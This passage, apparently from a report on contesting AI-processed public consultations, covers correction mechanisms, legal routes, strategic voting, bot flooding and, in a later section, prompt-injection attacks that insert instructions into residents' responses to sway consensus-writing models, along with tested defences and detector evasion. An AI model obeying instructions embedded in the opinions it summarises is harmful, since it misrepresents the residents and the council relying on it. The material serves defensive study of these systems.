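Suppose the council's statement says that residents expect closure to help the shops. One resident's remark supports this claim with a strength of 0.6 and another's counts against it with a strength of 0.4. The claim scores 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5, so it stays in. P5 then points out a remark about deliveries that the model missed, and the model counts it against the claim with a strength of 0.7. The two remarks against the claim have a combined strength of $1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.7) = 0.82$. This lowers the claim's score to 0.39, so it is removed from the statement.

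P5 can see exactly what the challenge did. The system guarantees that an added argument has a measurable effect, but the model still sets each argument's strength, so residents would need to be able to dispute those strengths too. Freedman and colleagues found that the system performed about as well as ordinary prompting on general-knowledge and medical questions, but answering those is a different task from judging what a group of residents thinks.

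### Disputing a summary in the room

People can also correct a summary while they are still together. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post about public consultation, describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool for this. Participants record small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes them and identifies themes. The group can then check, challenge and refine the analysis. The company behind Dembrane says it has handled almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations in two years, working with cities such as Amsterdam and Vienna.

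Mistakes are easier to fix while the speakers are present and remember what they said. But Consultation Guru notes that improving the analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative. Participants also have to object in front of others, which may be hard for a tenant whose landlord is at the table.

One apparent solution is to let software pass on objections anonymously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this with 96 people in Korea. Each group had three senior members and one junior member, and made two business decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI wrote its own arguments against the emerging majority view. In a third set of groups, the AI also rephrased the junior member's private messages and posted them as its own.

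The third version led junior members to participate more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. The seniors dismissed the messages as the work of a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. When the AI argued only on its own behalf, junior members were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. Neither version changed decisions much, since 80% of decisions across all the groups followed the seniors' preferences.

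The experiment was small, with only eight junior members in each version if the researchers divided the groups evenly. It also doesn't show that anonymity itself does harm, because the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from a person. A council could avoid this confusion by labelling an objection "one resident says", without a name, and keeping it separate from anything the software wrote.

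### Challenging the model on behalf of a group

P5 can correct one ranking, but a disability group that thinks the model misreads people who write very little needs a way to prove it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a formal scheme that could help. It applies to any model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

Here the outcome could be whether a participant prefers the weekend trial to closure. The operator keeps a random sample of participants who have given their real preferences, and doesn't use it to train the model. The procedure is then:

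1. A challenger names any group, such as people who wrote fewer than 20 words.
2. The operator measures the group's share of all participants, $\mu$, and the average error, $\Delta$. The error is the proportion of the group who really prefer the trial, minus the average probability the model predicted.
3. The challenge succeeds if $\mu|\Delta|$ reaches a threshold $T$ that the operator set in advance.
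4. If it succeeds, the operator adds $\Delta$ to the prediction for everyone in the group.

Suppose the group makes up 20% of participants, the model predicts an average 40% chance that each member prefers the trial, and 70% actually do. Then $\mu|\Delta| = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. With a threshold of 0.05, the challenge succeeds.

There is a limit to how many challenges can succeed. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by $\mu\Delta^2$. Since $\mu$ is at most 1,

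$$\mu\Delta^2 \ge (\mu\Delta)^2 \ge T^2$$

The average squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so at most $1/T^2$ challenges can succeed, which is 400 for a threshold of 0.05. If the model starts by giving everyone a 50% chance, its error is 0.25 and the limit is 100. Every successful challenge has to make the model more accurate overall, so two groups can't keep pushing the predictions back and forth forever.

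The full scheme adds a little random noise to the measurements and the threshold. This stops people from submitting many challenges until one succeeds through a quirk of the sample. The limit keeps the same general form, and the number of challenges one sample can handle grows exponentially with the sample's size.

Under this scheme, a group can be too small to win a challenge. With a threshold of 0.05, a group that makes up 4% of participants can never win, even if the model is wrong about every member. The correction also moves everyone in the group by the same amount, so predictions get worse for members who do prefer closure. If the operator corrects each pair of statements separately, the model might also predict that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which doesn't give the voting rule the complete ranking it needs.

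Roth and colleagues discuss what to do for Kasey, an imaginary person about whom two good models still disagree after a similar process has settled almost every other case. They suggest giving such rare cases more human attention, or using whichever prediction favours Kasey. Human attention works better in a consultation than in their own examples, because P5 can say which statement P5 prefers, whereas nobody can look up the true probability that a particular person will die within a year. Using the prediction that favours P5 works less well in a consultation, because it could deny P1 and P2 their first choice.

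### Power to change the outcome

There is some evidence that people care more about being able to change a result than about having it explained. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups use an algorithm to divide up food, which they kept. Participants rated the fairness of the division straight after the result, again after seeing how the algorithm worked and what everyone had wanted, and a third time after a chance to propose changes and discuss them as a group.

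Explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Seeing everyone's preferences and allocations made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Being able to change the division made it seem fairer to everyone.

Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the discussion may account for part of the improvement. Participants also had far more control than someone who files a complaint and waits, because they sat together, saw everyone's preferences and could swap a chocolate bar for a bag of crisps. The result is better evidence for giving residents a final choice between serious alternatives than for giving them a complaints form.

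Who reviews the complaint may matter too. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human one. Giving people a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. The council could use a model to sort complaints, but a person outside the department that wants the road closed should decide the disputed ones. The reply should show which evidence that person looked at.

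### Consensus and minority reports

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Alessandro Volpe's more basic objection to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out among themselves, and that Habermas never argued for organising deliberation around consensus. A critique in *Communications of the ACM* adds that disagreement and emotion help people understand one another's values, and that mutual respect requires people to deal with each other directly.

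If Volpe is right, a challenge made inside such a system can disappear from the result, because a model optimized for approval uses the objection to revise the next draft. Suppose P4 objects to closure, and the revised statement calls for closure "with good access for wheelchair users". P4 may still oppose closure, but the statement no longer shows any opposition.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. A statement can do this, but the team trained the machine to produce statements that people endorse, and people might endorse a vague statement as readily as an honest account of a dispute.

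In one set of experiments, the proportion of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase in a comparison experiment where people rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Overall, the initial majority gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups shown more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, which is some evidence against simple pressure to conform. Volpe could accept all of this and still object, because the figures don't show whether agreement was the right aim.

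Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) raise another possibility in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*: participants may trust the system because they misunderstand how its designers set it up, including how it ranks statements. Showing people their predicted rankings would be one way to test this.

Volpe's criticism applies most strongly when a consensus statement replaces discussion and is all that the council sees. The operator could show the council more by publishing a minority report next to the statement, setting out the views of people who reject it, much as courts publish dissenting judges' opinions. For the high street, the operator might report that two of the five residents put permanent closure last, one because they want a trial first and the other because they want wider pavements.

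P4 could reasonably want this more than a recount that leaves closure in first place. It doesn't change the result, though, so it can't replace an appeal for P5. The dissenters should write the report or approve its wording, because a model that overlooked their view might also state it badly. The report should give the number of people behind each view, so that readers don't mistake three dissenters among 1,000 for half the town. In a group of five, P4 should be able to keep their reasons out of the report, since neighbours might recognise them.

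### Flooding, delay and unequal access

Zaghouani proposes a detailed process for challenging a result, which nobody has yet tested. Participants can flag any clause that misrepresents them and explain why in up to 100 words. The system offers two or three alternative wordings, and unresolved disputes go to a human. Reviews should take no more than four hours. If 20% of active participants object to a text, the operator must reconsider it.

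In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them argue for disabled access. One of the 12 complains that a clause about "inclusive design" leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which was their main point. The system proposes new wordings, and the participant picks one.

This gives a small group an effective way to correct the text, but it also lets one person reword a statement made in the name of 199 others. Zaghouani's proposal that the whole group vote on the final version is therefore essential here. The 20% rule is less useful to the same 12 people, because it takes 40 participants to force a reconsideration.

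To prevent a flood of challenges, each person gets three per round, and people from underrepresented groups get more. Zaghouani's sample formula is $3 + 2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's share of participants. That gives members of a 6% group 4.88 challenges and members of a 50% group 4, so both get four if the operator rounds down.

Even a limit of three challenges per person could overwhelm the reviewers. If all 200 people used all three, a human reviewer spending five minutes on each of the 600 challenges would need 50 hours. The council can reduce the work by grouping complaints that make the same point and answering them together. It can also label its statement provisional until the deadline, so that nobody orders the bollards before P5 can object.

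Limiting the number of complaints doesn't help people who never file one. Zaghouani warns that participants with more time, better digital skills or more experience of institutions may dominate the challenges as well as the original discussion. People who struggle to put their views into words may also find it hardest to complain. Tessler and colleagues suggest an AI coach that asks questions to help participants express themselves, but warn that one-to-one coaching risks manipulation.

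The council can check whether its route reaches these residents by comparing complaints with the errors it finds in a random sample. If the model misreads people who write in a second language twice as often as others, but they rarely complain, the council should contact them and ask for their rankings.

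## Challenging an AI-processed consultation in law

If the council refuses to correct P5's ranking and permanently closes the high street, P5 could turn to data protection and AI law, which give people rights over automated decisions about them, or to consultation law, which governs how public bodies must treat consultation responses. Consultation law fits P5's complaint much better, although no court appears to have applied it to AI analysis yet.

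### Rights over automated decisions

| Provision | Applies from | What it covers | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | decisions that software makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects on the person | human intervention, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | 5 February 2026 | decisions with such effects in which no human had a meaningful part | the same, plus information about the decision |
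| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026, though the rules on which systems are high-risk start later | decisions with such effects that rest on a listed high-risk AI system and that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 in effect bans such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the member states' draft of May 2026 kept the broader rewrite but restored the phrase "right not to be subject", which preserves the ban in principle. The member states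 agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks could start. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the law on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. The law firm Littler notes that the tighter restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data. That category includes political opinions, so it may include what residents write about a road closure.

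These provisions cover a refused loan because it is a decision about one applicant, but the council's statement isn't a decision about P5. The UK text requires an effect on the "data subject", the person whose data the software processes, and publishing a statement does not change P5's legal position. Closing the road might seriously affect some residents, but councillors make that decision, and it applies to everyone who uses the street.

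The councillors' involvement may not be a complete defence. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as itself a decision where lenders rely heavily on it. By analogy, a statement that councillors adopt without question might count as the decision. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the statement describes a group rather than one person.

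P6 has a slightly better case, because the spam filter made an automated decision about P6's message alone. P6 would still have to persuade a court that losing a say in a consultation affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to uses that Annex III lists as high-risk, and consultation analysis isn't one. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* describes draft Commission guidelines on this entry, with a final version due by the end of 2026. Under the draft, the system must aim to influence voters, and people must be directly exposed to its output. This includes an app that recommends parties to voters but not software that counts ballots. An ordinary consultation would not come under Article 86, though a campaign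 that used an aggregator to write a "what your neighbours think" leaflet before a referendum might.

Even that campaign would face little risk from Article 86 yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendments did not change the article's text. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the article's starting date. But it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

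Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but only about a breach of the Act. An organisation could breach Article 50, for example, by not disclosing that AI wrote a text it published to inform people about matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 would not help P5 if the council published an incorrect statement and disclosed that AI wrote it.

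Ordinary data protection rights are more useful. A predicted ranking that the council stores under P5's name is probably personal data, so P5 can ask for a copy and ask the council to correct it. The UK has also had a statutory regime for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. P5 might get the evidence this way, but correcting the record would not oblige the council to recount. The request could also fail if the council removed names before the model ran and can no longer tell which ranking is P5's.

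### The Gunning principles

In the UK, a public body that consults people on a proposal has to do it fairly. The usual test comes from a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent, *ex parte Gunning*, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in *Moseley* in 2014, as The Consultation Institute, a body that develops standards for consultations, explains. The test has four parts:

1. The public body consults while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
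2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal and respond intelligently.
3. It allows enough time for this.
4. It conscientiously considers the responses before it decides.

The test does not apply to some exercises that look like consultations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) describes a ruling that the principles did not apply where an authority only wanted information for future proposals. Randhawa (2025), in *Public law update*, finds that courts are narrowing when the principles apply. This matters for aggregators because operators often use them for open questions. A council that asks "What should the high street be like?" may not be putting forward a proposal, as it would be if it asked "Should we close the high street to cars?" An English council would still have to publish a draft traffic order and consider objections before closing the road permanently,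 so P5 would get another chance to object.

Ministers must consider consultation responses conscientiously, but they can decide against the majority. In 2022 the UK government decided to let employment agencies supply workers to cover for strikers. Most responses to a 2015 consultation had opposed this, and ministers did not consult again (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2023). The High Court quashed the new regulations in 2023 because the minister responsible had not properly considered the 2015 responses.

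Courts let decision-makers such as councillors rely on officials' summaries instead of reading every response, provided that the summaries are fair and cover the points that matter. A court could apply the same standard to a model's summary, and would probably start with the material the councillors were given. If residents warned that ambulances use the high street and the summary left this out, the councillors can't have considered it, whether an official or a model made the mistake. One misread ranking would seldom matter in a large consultation, but in a group of five it led councillors to believe that a majority ranked closure first.

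The court could also ask who checked the model's work. The Consultation Institute thinks the main legal risk is letting an AI analyse the responses on its own. DSIT describes the output of Consult, the government's tool, as an initial indication of the themes, which analysts then build on. How much they build on it will vary. In the water review, the experts spent 22 hours checking, or about a second and a half per response, so they can't have read them all. Reading a well-chosen sample might satisfy a court, but the government would need a record of what the experts read.

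Software that removes duplicates creates a different risk. The Consultation Institute warns that deleting 500 identical campaign emails breaches the fourth principle, while treating each one as independent evidence distorts the analysis. It advises public bodies to count every submission, combine the duplicated content and record their method before anyone asks about it.

How often officials ran the model could also be evidence of whether they consulted with an open mind. In a 2024 case about the West Midlands police and crime commissioner, the judge considered whether the government had kept an open mind when it consulted. 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that predetermination differs from mere predisposition. An official who favours a proposed closure is only predisposed, but one who reran the model until it recommended closure would struggle to claim an open mind.

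P4 has a separate argument based on the equality duty. Public bodies must have due regard to equality when they make decisions, and The Consultation Institute argues that an equality assessment with undetected AI errors may not meet this duty. If the summary dropped P4's point about wheelchair access, the council may have closed the road without knowing about the problem.

### The American duty to answer comments

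A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency must consider the comments and respond to significant ones in the final rule. Broadly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that would, if correct, give the agency a reason to change the rule. The number of people who sent it matters much less. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer a concern that commenters had raised.

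A single unusual comment can matter more than 10,000 copies of a form letter, which the agency can answer once. Suppose a comment points out a calculation error in the proposal, but the agency's model classifies it as "general opposition". The agency may never reply to it, and a court could set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision without adequate reasoning. An agency that uses a model should therefore be more concerned about the few comments that fit none of the model's categories than about the model's average accuracy.

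It is less clear whether the law requires people to read the comments themselves. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points out that legal scholars have assumed the decision-makers under review are human. Lawyers at Governing for Impact, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, argue that the APA plausibly requires substantive human involvement, so an agency could not let a model rebut comments and then rubber-stamp the result. Another article in the same journal adds that agencies must explain their deliberation, which is hard when they use a company's model and don't know how the company trained it.

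The point about training seems weak when a model only sorts comments, because officials can check its output against the comments, as they would check a contractor's work. The argument about human involvement is stronger but harder to prove. Courts usually presume that officials considered the material before them, so a commenter needs records to show otherwise.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, and former officials warn that courts could overturn rules as a result. The available guidance is mostly general advice. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, suggests that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to help outsiders review their AI systems, as quoted by the campaign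 group Public Citizen. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) describes a university researcher's framework for analysing comments with AI while preserving transparency and due process, but no agency has to follow it.

### Lawsuits so far

No UK or US court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether AI analysis of responses made a consultation unlawful. The closest lawsuits seek government records. In July 2025 Student Defense, a legal organisation for students, asked the US Department of Education whether and how it was using AI to analyse public comments. Student Defense (2025) sued in October under the Freedom of Information Act, alleging that the department had failed to respond. Democracy Forward, another legal organisation, has sued for records about AI and deregulation, after the head of the federal personnel office suggested using AI to summarise comments. If either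 lawsuit succeeds, the documents released might support a challenge to a rule.

In May 2026, a US judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling more than $100 million of humanities grants, JBizNews reports. Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency had used ChatGPT to help pick out grants related to diversity. One museum lost $349,000 for a new heating and cooling system. The case is only an analogy for a challenge to a consultation, since nobody had consulted the public and each grant holder had lost money. The challengers also knew from court filings how staff had used ChatGPT, which people who comment on a proposed rule usually can't find out.

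### What a successful challenge gets

In England, P5 would have to bring a claim for judicial review promptly, and normally within three months. The Consultation Institute's *Implications of the Gunning Principles* describes judicial review as very costly even for the winner, and as a way to block or delay a proposal. If P5 won, the court could quash the decision to close the road, but it would not normally rewrite the collective statement or declare that residents want a weekend trial. The council could then consult again, consider the responses properly and still close the road.

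A court that finds a consultation unlawful doesn't always order a new one. In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court declared a consultation on council tax support unlawful but declined to order the council to repeat it. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. A challenge based on P4's misread ranking would probably fail, because correcting it alone leaves closure in first place. A challenge based on P5's has a better chance, since correcting that ranking makes the trial win. The council might reply that it would have closed the road regardless of the statement's contents, but this would be hard to believe if it had cited the statement to justify the closure.

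If a US court finds that an agency ignored a significant comment, it usually sends the rule back, sometimes cancelling it in the meantime. The agency then has to answer the comment, but it can reject the point if it gives good reasons. Someone who mainly wants an accurate summary will probably do better with the operator's internal review, if there is one.

Consultation law does not cover private developers that consult the public, for example on rules for a chatbot. The Gunning principles bind only public bodies and the APA binds only federal agencies, so a company can misreport what people said without breaching either. But when a contractor analyses responses for a council, the council remains answerable for its decision.

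Participants in a company's consultation keep their data protection rights where the GDPR applies. They might also have a claim under contract or consumer law if the company promised to adopt the result and didn't. If the company's model predicted a participant's ranking wrongly, that person could probably get a copy of the prediction and have it corrected, but the company would not have to redo the count.

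## Publishing the procedure without making it easy to manipulate

Publishing the council's rule, tie-break and prompt in advance helps P5 check the result, but it also helps P1 and P2 plan what to write. Both want permanent closure, and the weekend trial wins once the council has corrected P5's ranking.

If the council counts rankings, P1 and P2 need to know roughly what the other residents have submitted, as well as the published details, to manipulate the result. If it adds up scores, they can exaggerate theirs without knowing anything about the others.

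### False rankings

A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, and almost no voting rule is. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to every rule that picks a single winner without using chance and allows any of three or more options to win. As Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) state it in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, any such rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that for some set of ballots a voter gets a better result by misreporting. This is true whether or not the operator publishes the rule.

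Take the five residents' sincere rankings, with P5's corrected:

| Resident | Sincere ranking | Ranking submitted |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A B C | A C B |
| P2 | A B C | A C B |
| P3 | B C A | B C A |
| P4 | C B A | C B A |
| P5 | B A C | B A C |

On the sincere rankings, the weekend trial (B) beats closure (A) by 3 to 2 and wider pavements (C) by 4 to 1. But P1 and P2 falsely rank the trial last, so C beats B. The majorities then form a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 3 to 2, and the Schulze method leaves all three statements undefeated.

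If the council has announced that ties go to whichever statement comes first on its list, P1 and P2 have won permanent closure. If it has announced that ties will be settled by a lottery drawn after the count, they have only a one-in-three chance of permanent closure and an equal chance of wider pavements, their last choice.

The lottery makes lying less attractive, but P1 can still gain from it. Suppose P1 values closure at 7 out of 10, the trial at 4 and pavements at 0. The lottery is worth 3.7 to P1 on average, less than the certain 4 from honest rankings. If P1 instead values pavements at 2, the lottery is worth 4.3, so P1 does better on average by lying.

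This manipulation takes two people. If P2's sincere ranking had been A C B, P1 could have done it alone. The theorem describes that kind of manipulation, by one person.

In a simulated election, P1 and P2 would have to do this through what they write, for example by saying that a trial would be the worst of both worlds. If the council publishes its prompts and uses a model that anyone can download, they can test different wordings at home until the model predicts A C B. If residents can confirm their rankings, P1 and P2 don't need to test wordings, because they can enter the false ranking directly.

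P1 and P2 still need to know what the others will submit. If P5's ranking were B C A, the same lie would make wider pavements beat both other statements, whereas the trial would win if P1 and P2 were honest. The other three residents could submit 216 combinations of rankings. With ties going to A, the lie changes the winner from the trial to closure in 12 of these, makes no difference in 186, and makes wider pavements win in 18. In 12 of those 18, closure would have won if P1 and P2 had been honest. If every combination were equally likely, they would do better to be honest, even if they knew the rule and the tie-break.

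Hiding other people's submissions protects a national consultation from manipulation more than it protects a meeting of five residents, because neighbours who have argued about cars for a year can guess what the others will submit better than strangers can.

Some rules are harder to exploit than others when information is limited. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters. The Borda count was easier for the networks to manipulate than instant runoff. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a similar test for language models acting as voters, but they report no results for any model yet. Such results would matter for platforms where agents rank statements for their users.

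### Exaggerated scores

An aggregator that adds up strengths of preference is easier to exploit. Suppose the council's model reads each opinion and scores how much its writer would like closure and the trial, from 0 to 10:

| Resident | Closure | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7 | 4 |
| P2 | 7 | 4 |
| P3 | 3 | 6 |
| P4 | 3 | 5 |
| P5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 26 |

The trial leads by one point. P1 then writes that closure is the street's last hope and a trial would be a disaster, and the model scores P1 at 10 for closure and 0 for the trial. Closure now leads 28 to 22, although three of the five residents still prefer the trial.

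With two options, exaggerating can never hurt P1 and sometimes helps, whatever the others' scores are, so keeping their opinions secret doesn't prevent it. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help much either, because people who want to persuade a reader tend to write forcefully anyway. The model could also give P1 the same 10 and 0 by mistake if P1 just writes bluntly.

If all five residents exaggerate as much as possible, the trial wins by 30 to 20, which is the 3 to 2 majority vote multiplied by ten. Summed scores disadvantage people who describe their feelings accurately when others don't. An operator may be using such a rule without realising it, for instance if it prompts the model to take account of how strongly people feel.

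### Flooding a consultation

In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on smoking and vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and judged 90,835 of them (76%) to be fraudulent submissions by bots, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the case, which the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes as the first documented large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

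If every response had been counted, the bots would have reversed the result, with 81.3% of respondents appearing to oppose the restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports from the study that 79.6% supported them after the flagged responses were removed. Maani and Gilmore could not establish who sent the bots. News reports called them AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology used.

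The flagged responses were crude. None contained any written text, and all but two answered only three questions. Officials recognised them because their data didn't fit the path a person takes through the form, and because many copies came from a few IP addresses. The consultation's privacy notice did not list IP addresses among the data collected until four days after the consultation opened, according to an update note on the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023). An operator should decide before opening a consultation what information it will need to recognise a flood of such responses.

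A language model that read only the written answers would not have encountered these bots, but it would be more exposed to mass-produced written answers. Assuming a price of $5 per million tokens, generating 90,000 different opinions of 65 words each would cost about $40, and a search for duplicates wouldn't find them.

Flooding a consultation with bot responses works against any method that counts them, so the sender did not need to know how the government would analyse the responses. Whether to publish the filter is a harder question, because a sender who knew its thresholds could stay just below them. This gives the health department a fair reason for secrecy. It has not disclosed its exact detection methods, and it refused to give the researchers the metadata, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. But the filter discarded three quarters of the responses and reversed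 the balance of opinion, and the researchers could not check whether it had discarded the right ones. An independent auditor with confidential access could have checked this without revealing anything to future senders.

Discarding genuine responses is a real risk, because ordinary people also respond in large numbers when someone organises them. The writer Rutger Bregman dismissed the respondents to an EU consultation on tobacco taxes as "corporate sock puppets". The British magazine The Critic replied that the consultation's 18,480 responses were not many for taxes that would affect tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million people had answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time.

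Some submissions are neither clearly genuine nor clearly automated. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, a page by an anti-smoking campaign group, makes the accusation in its title but also describes manufacturers mobilising their own customer networks. A filter for automated traffic would let through an AI-written letter sent by a real customer. The operator has to decide in advance how to count such letters and publish that decision, since it concerns whose views count and gives an attacker little help.

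### Instructions hidden in responses

A participant can also try to take control of the model through prompt injection, by writing a response that contains an instruction to the model. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested this on real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. For 62 policy questions, they replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and had three small models write consensus statements with and without it. They checked whether the attack changed which side the statement took.

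The attacks worked best when the group was evenly divided. The models more often kept to the majority view when there was one. Attacks phrased as orders, or as claims that agreement was impossible, tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, though the results varied a lot.

Some of the effect in divided groups may come from the opinions the attacks expressed rather than from the injected instructions. Each attack replaced a genuine opinion and usually argued for one side, so in a group of about five it also changed the balance of opinion that the model was supposed to report. If two people are for a policy, two are against and one is unsure, replacing the unsure opinion with an ordinary one in favour should also tip the statement. Comparing each attack with an honest opinion on the same side would show how much the instruction itself added.

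The researchers then combined three defences:

1. A detector looks for injected instructions and deletes any response that contains one. It caught 99.31% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions.
2. Software reduces each remaining opinion to a position (for, against or unclear) and a few bullet points, which leaves less room for an instruction to survive.
3. Further training rewards the model for writing statements that match the group's average position.

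The first two steps together gave inconsistent results, and in divided groups they sometimes did worse than no defence. The training produced most of the improvement. With all three steps, attacks against a clear majority almost never reversed the statement's position, and most of the remaining failures were statements that became vague. In evenly divided groups, the model still often wrote a statement that took a side.

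The defences had drawbacks even without an attack. The defended model changed the statement's position less than 20% of the time for most groups, but at least 55% of the time for groups leaning about halfway towards disagreement. The bullet points can also lose or distort what a person meant, so they would add another step at which P5's original opinion could be misread.

These tests used small models and attacks that a person could read, and none involved attackers who knew the defences, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a current large model. Gudiño and colleagues warn that people can design inputs to get past a publicly known detector, and they suggest keeping the model that writes the bullet points private. Keeping it private may be sensible, but residents then can't check a step that rewrites everything they said, so the operator would have to show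 each resident their own bullet points and give the auditor the model.

Some safeguards work even if attackers know about them. Gudiño and colleagues suggest drafting statements in small groups first, so that an attack initially affects only one group's draft. They also suggest letting participants choose among summaries, so that they can reject a manipulated one. An operator can also publish a rule against giving the model instructions, since nobody needs to do so to state a view. A person should review any deletion that a resident disputes, because someone who writes "ignore the traders, they always complain" may be giving the council an opinion rather than instructing the model.

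### Auditing and honesty in school choice

Research on assigning pupils to schools suggests that easily audited rules may encourage people to misreport their preferences. Suppose three pupils, Ana, Ben and Cal, are applying to three schools with one place each. The pupils all prefer North, then South, then East. North gives Ana priority, and South puts Ben ahead of Cal.

Under a rule called Immediate Acceptance, each school fills its places from the pupils who listed it first, and only then considers those who listed it second. If everyone is honest, Ana gets North, Ben gets South and Cal gets East. But if Cal lists South first, Cal gets South's only place in the first round, before North has turned Ben down. Cal does better by misreporting, and Ben misses out on South because he ranked the schools honestly.

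Deferred Acceptance removes this advantage by making every offer provisional. South holds a place for Cal until North rejects Ben, then gives it to Ben, who has higher priority. Cal ends up at East either way.

Immediate Acceptance, however, is easier to audit than Deferred Acceptance. Grigoryan and Möller (2024) show in *Auditability in School Choice* that the private information of two applicants is enough to expose any departure from Immediate Acceptance. Some departures from Deferred Acceptance can be detected only with information about nearly all the applicants. Two applicants can still show that a school ignored a priority, but an incorrect outcome can respect every priority and leave some pupils worse off than Deferred Acceptance would have.

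They examine two other rules. In Serial Dictatorship, pupils pick places one after another in a fixed order. Top Trading Cycles lets pupils trade their priorities at different schools.

| Rule | Applicants needed to expose any error | Can a pupil gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate Acceptance | two | yes |
| Serial Dictatorship | two | no |
| Deferred Acceptance | nearly all, in some cases | no |
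| Top Trading Cycles | nearly all, in some cases | no |

Serial Dictatorship is both easy to audit and strategy-proof, so the two goals don't always conflict. Its drawback is that it uses one fixed order instead of the separate priorities that schools might give to siblings or to children who live nearby. The economists Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver define auditability differently, and in their work it goes together with strategy-proofness. So whether the goals conflict depends partly on what the auditor must be able to check.

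Having residents pick in order doesn't work for a council that publishes one statement for everyone, because the first resident picks the statement and nobody else has a choice. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem allows such a dictatorship, but residents presumably wouldn't accept it.

### The case for a secret rule

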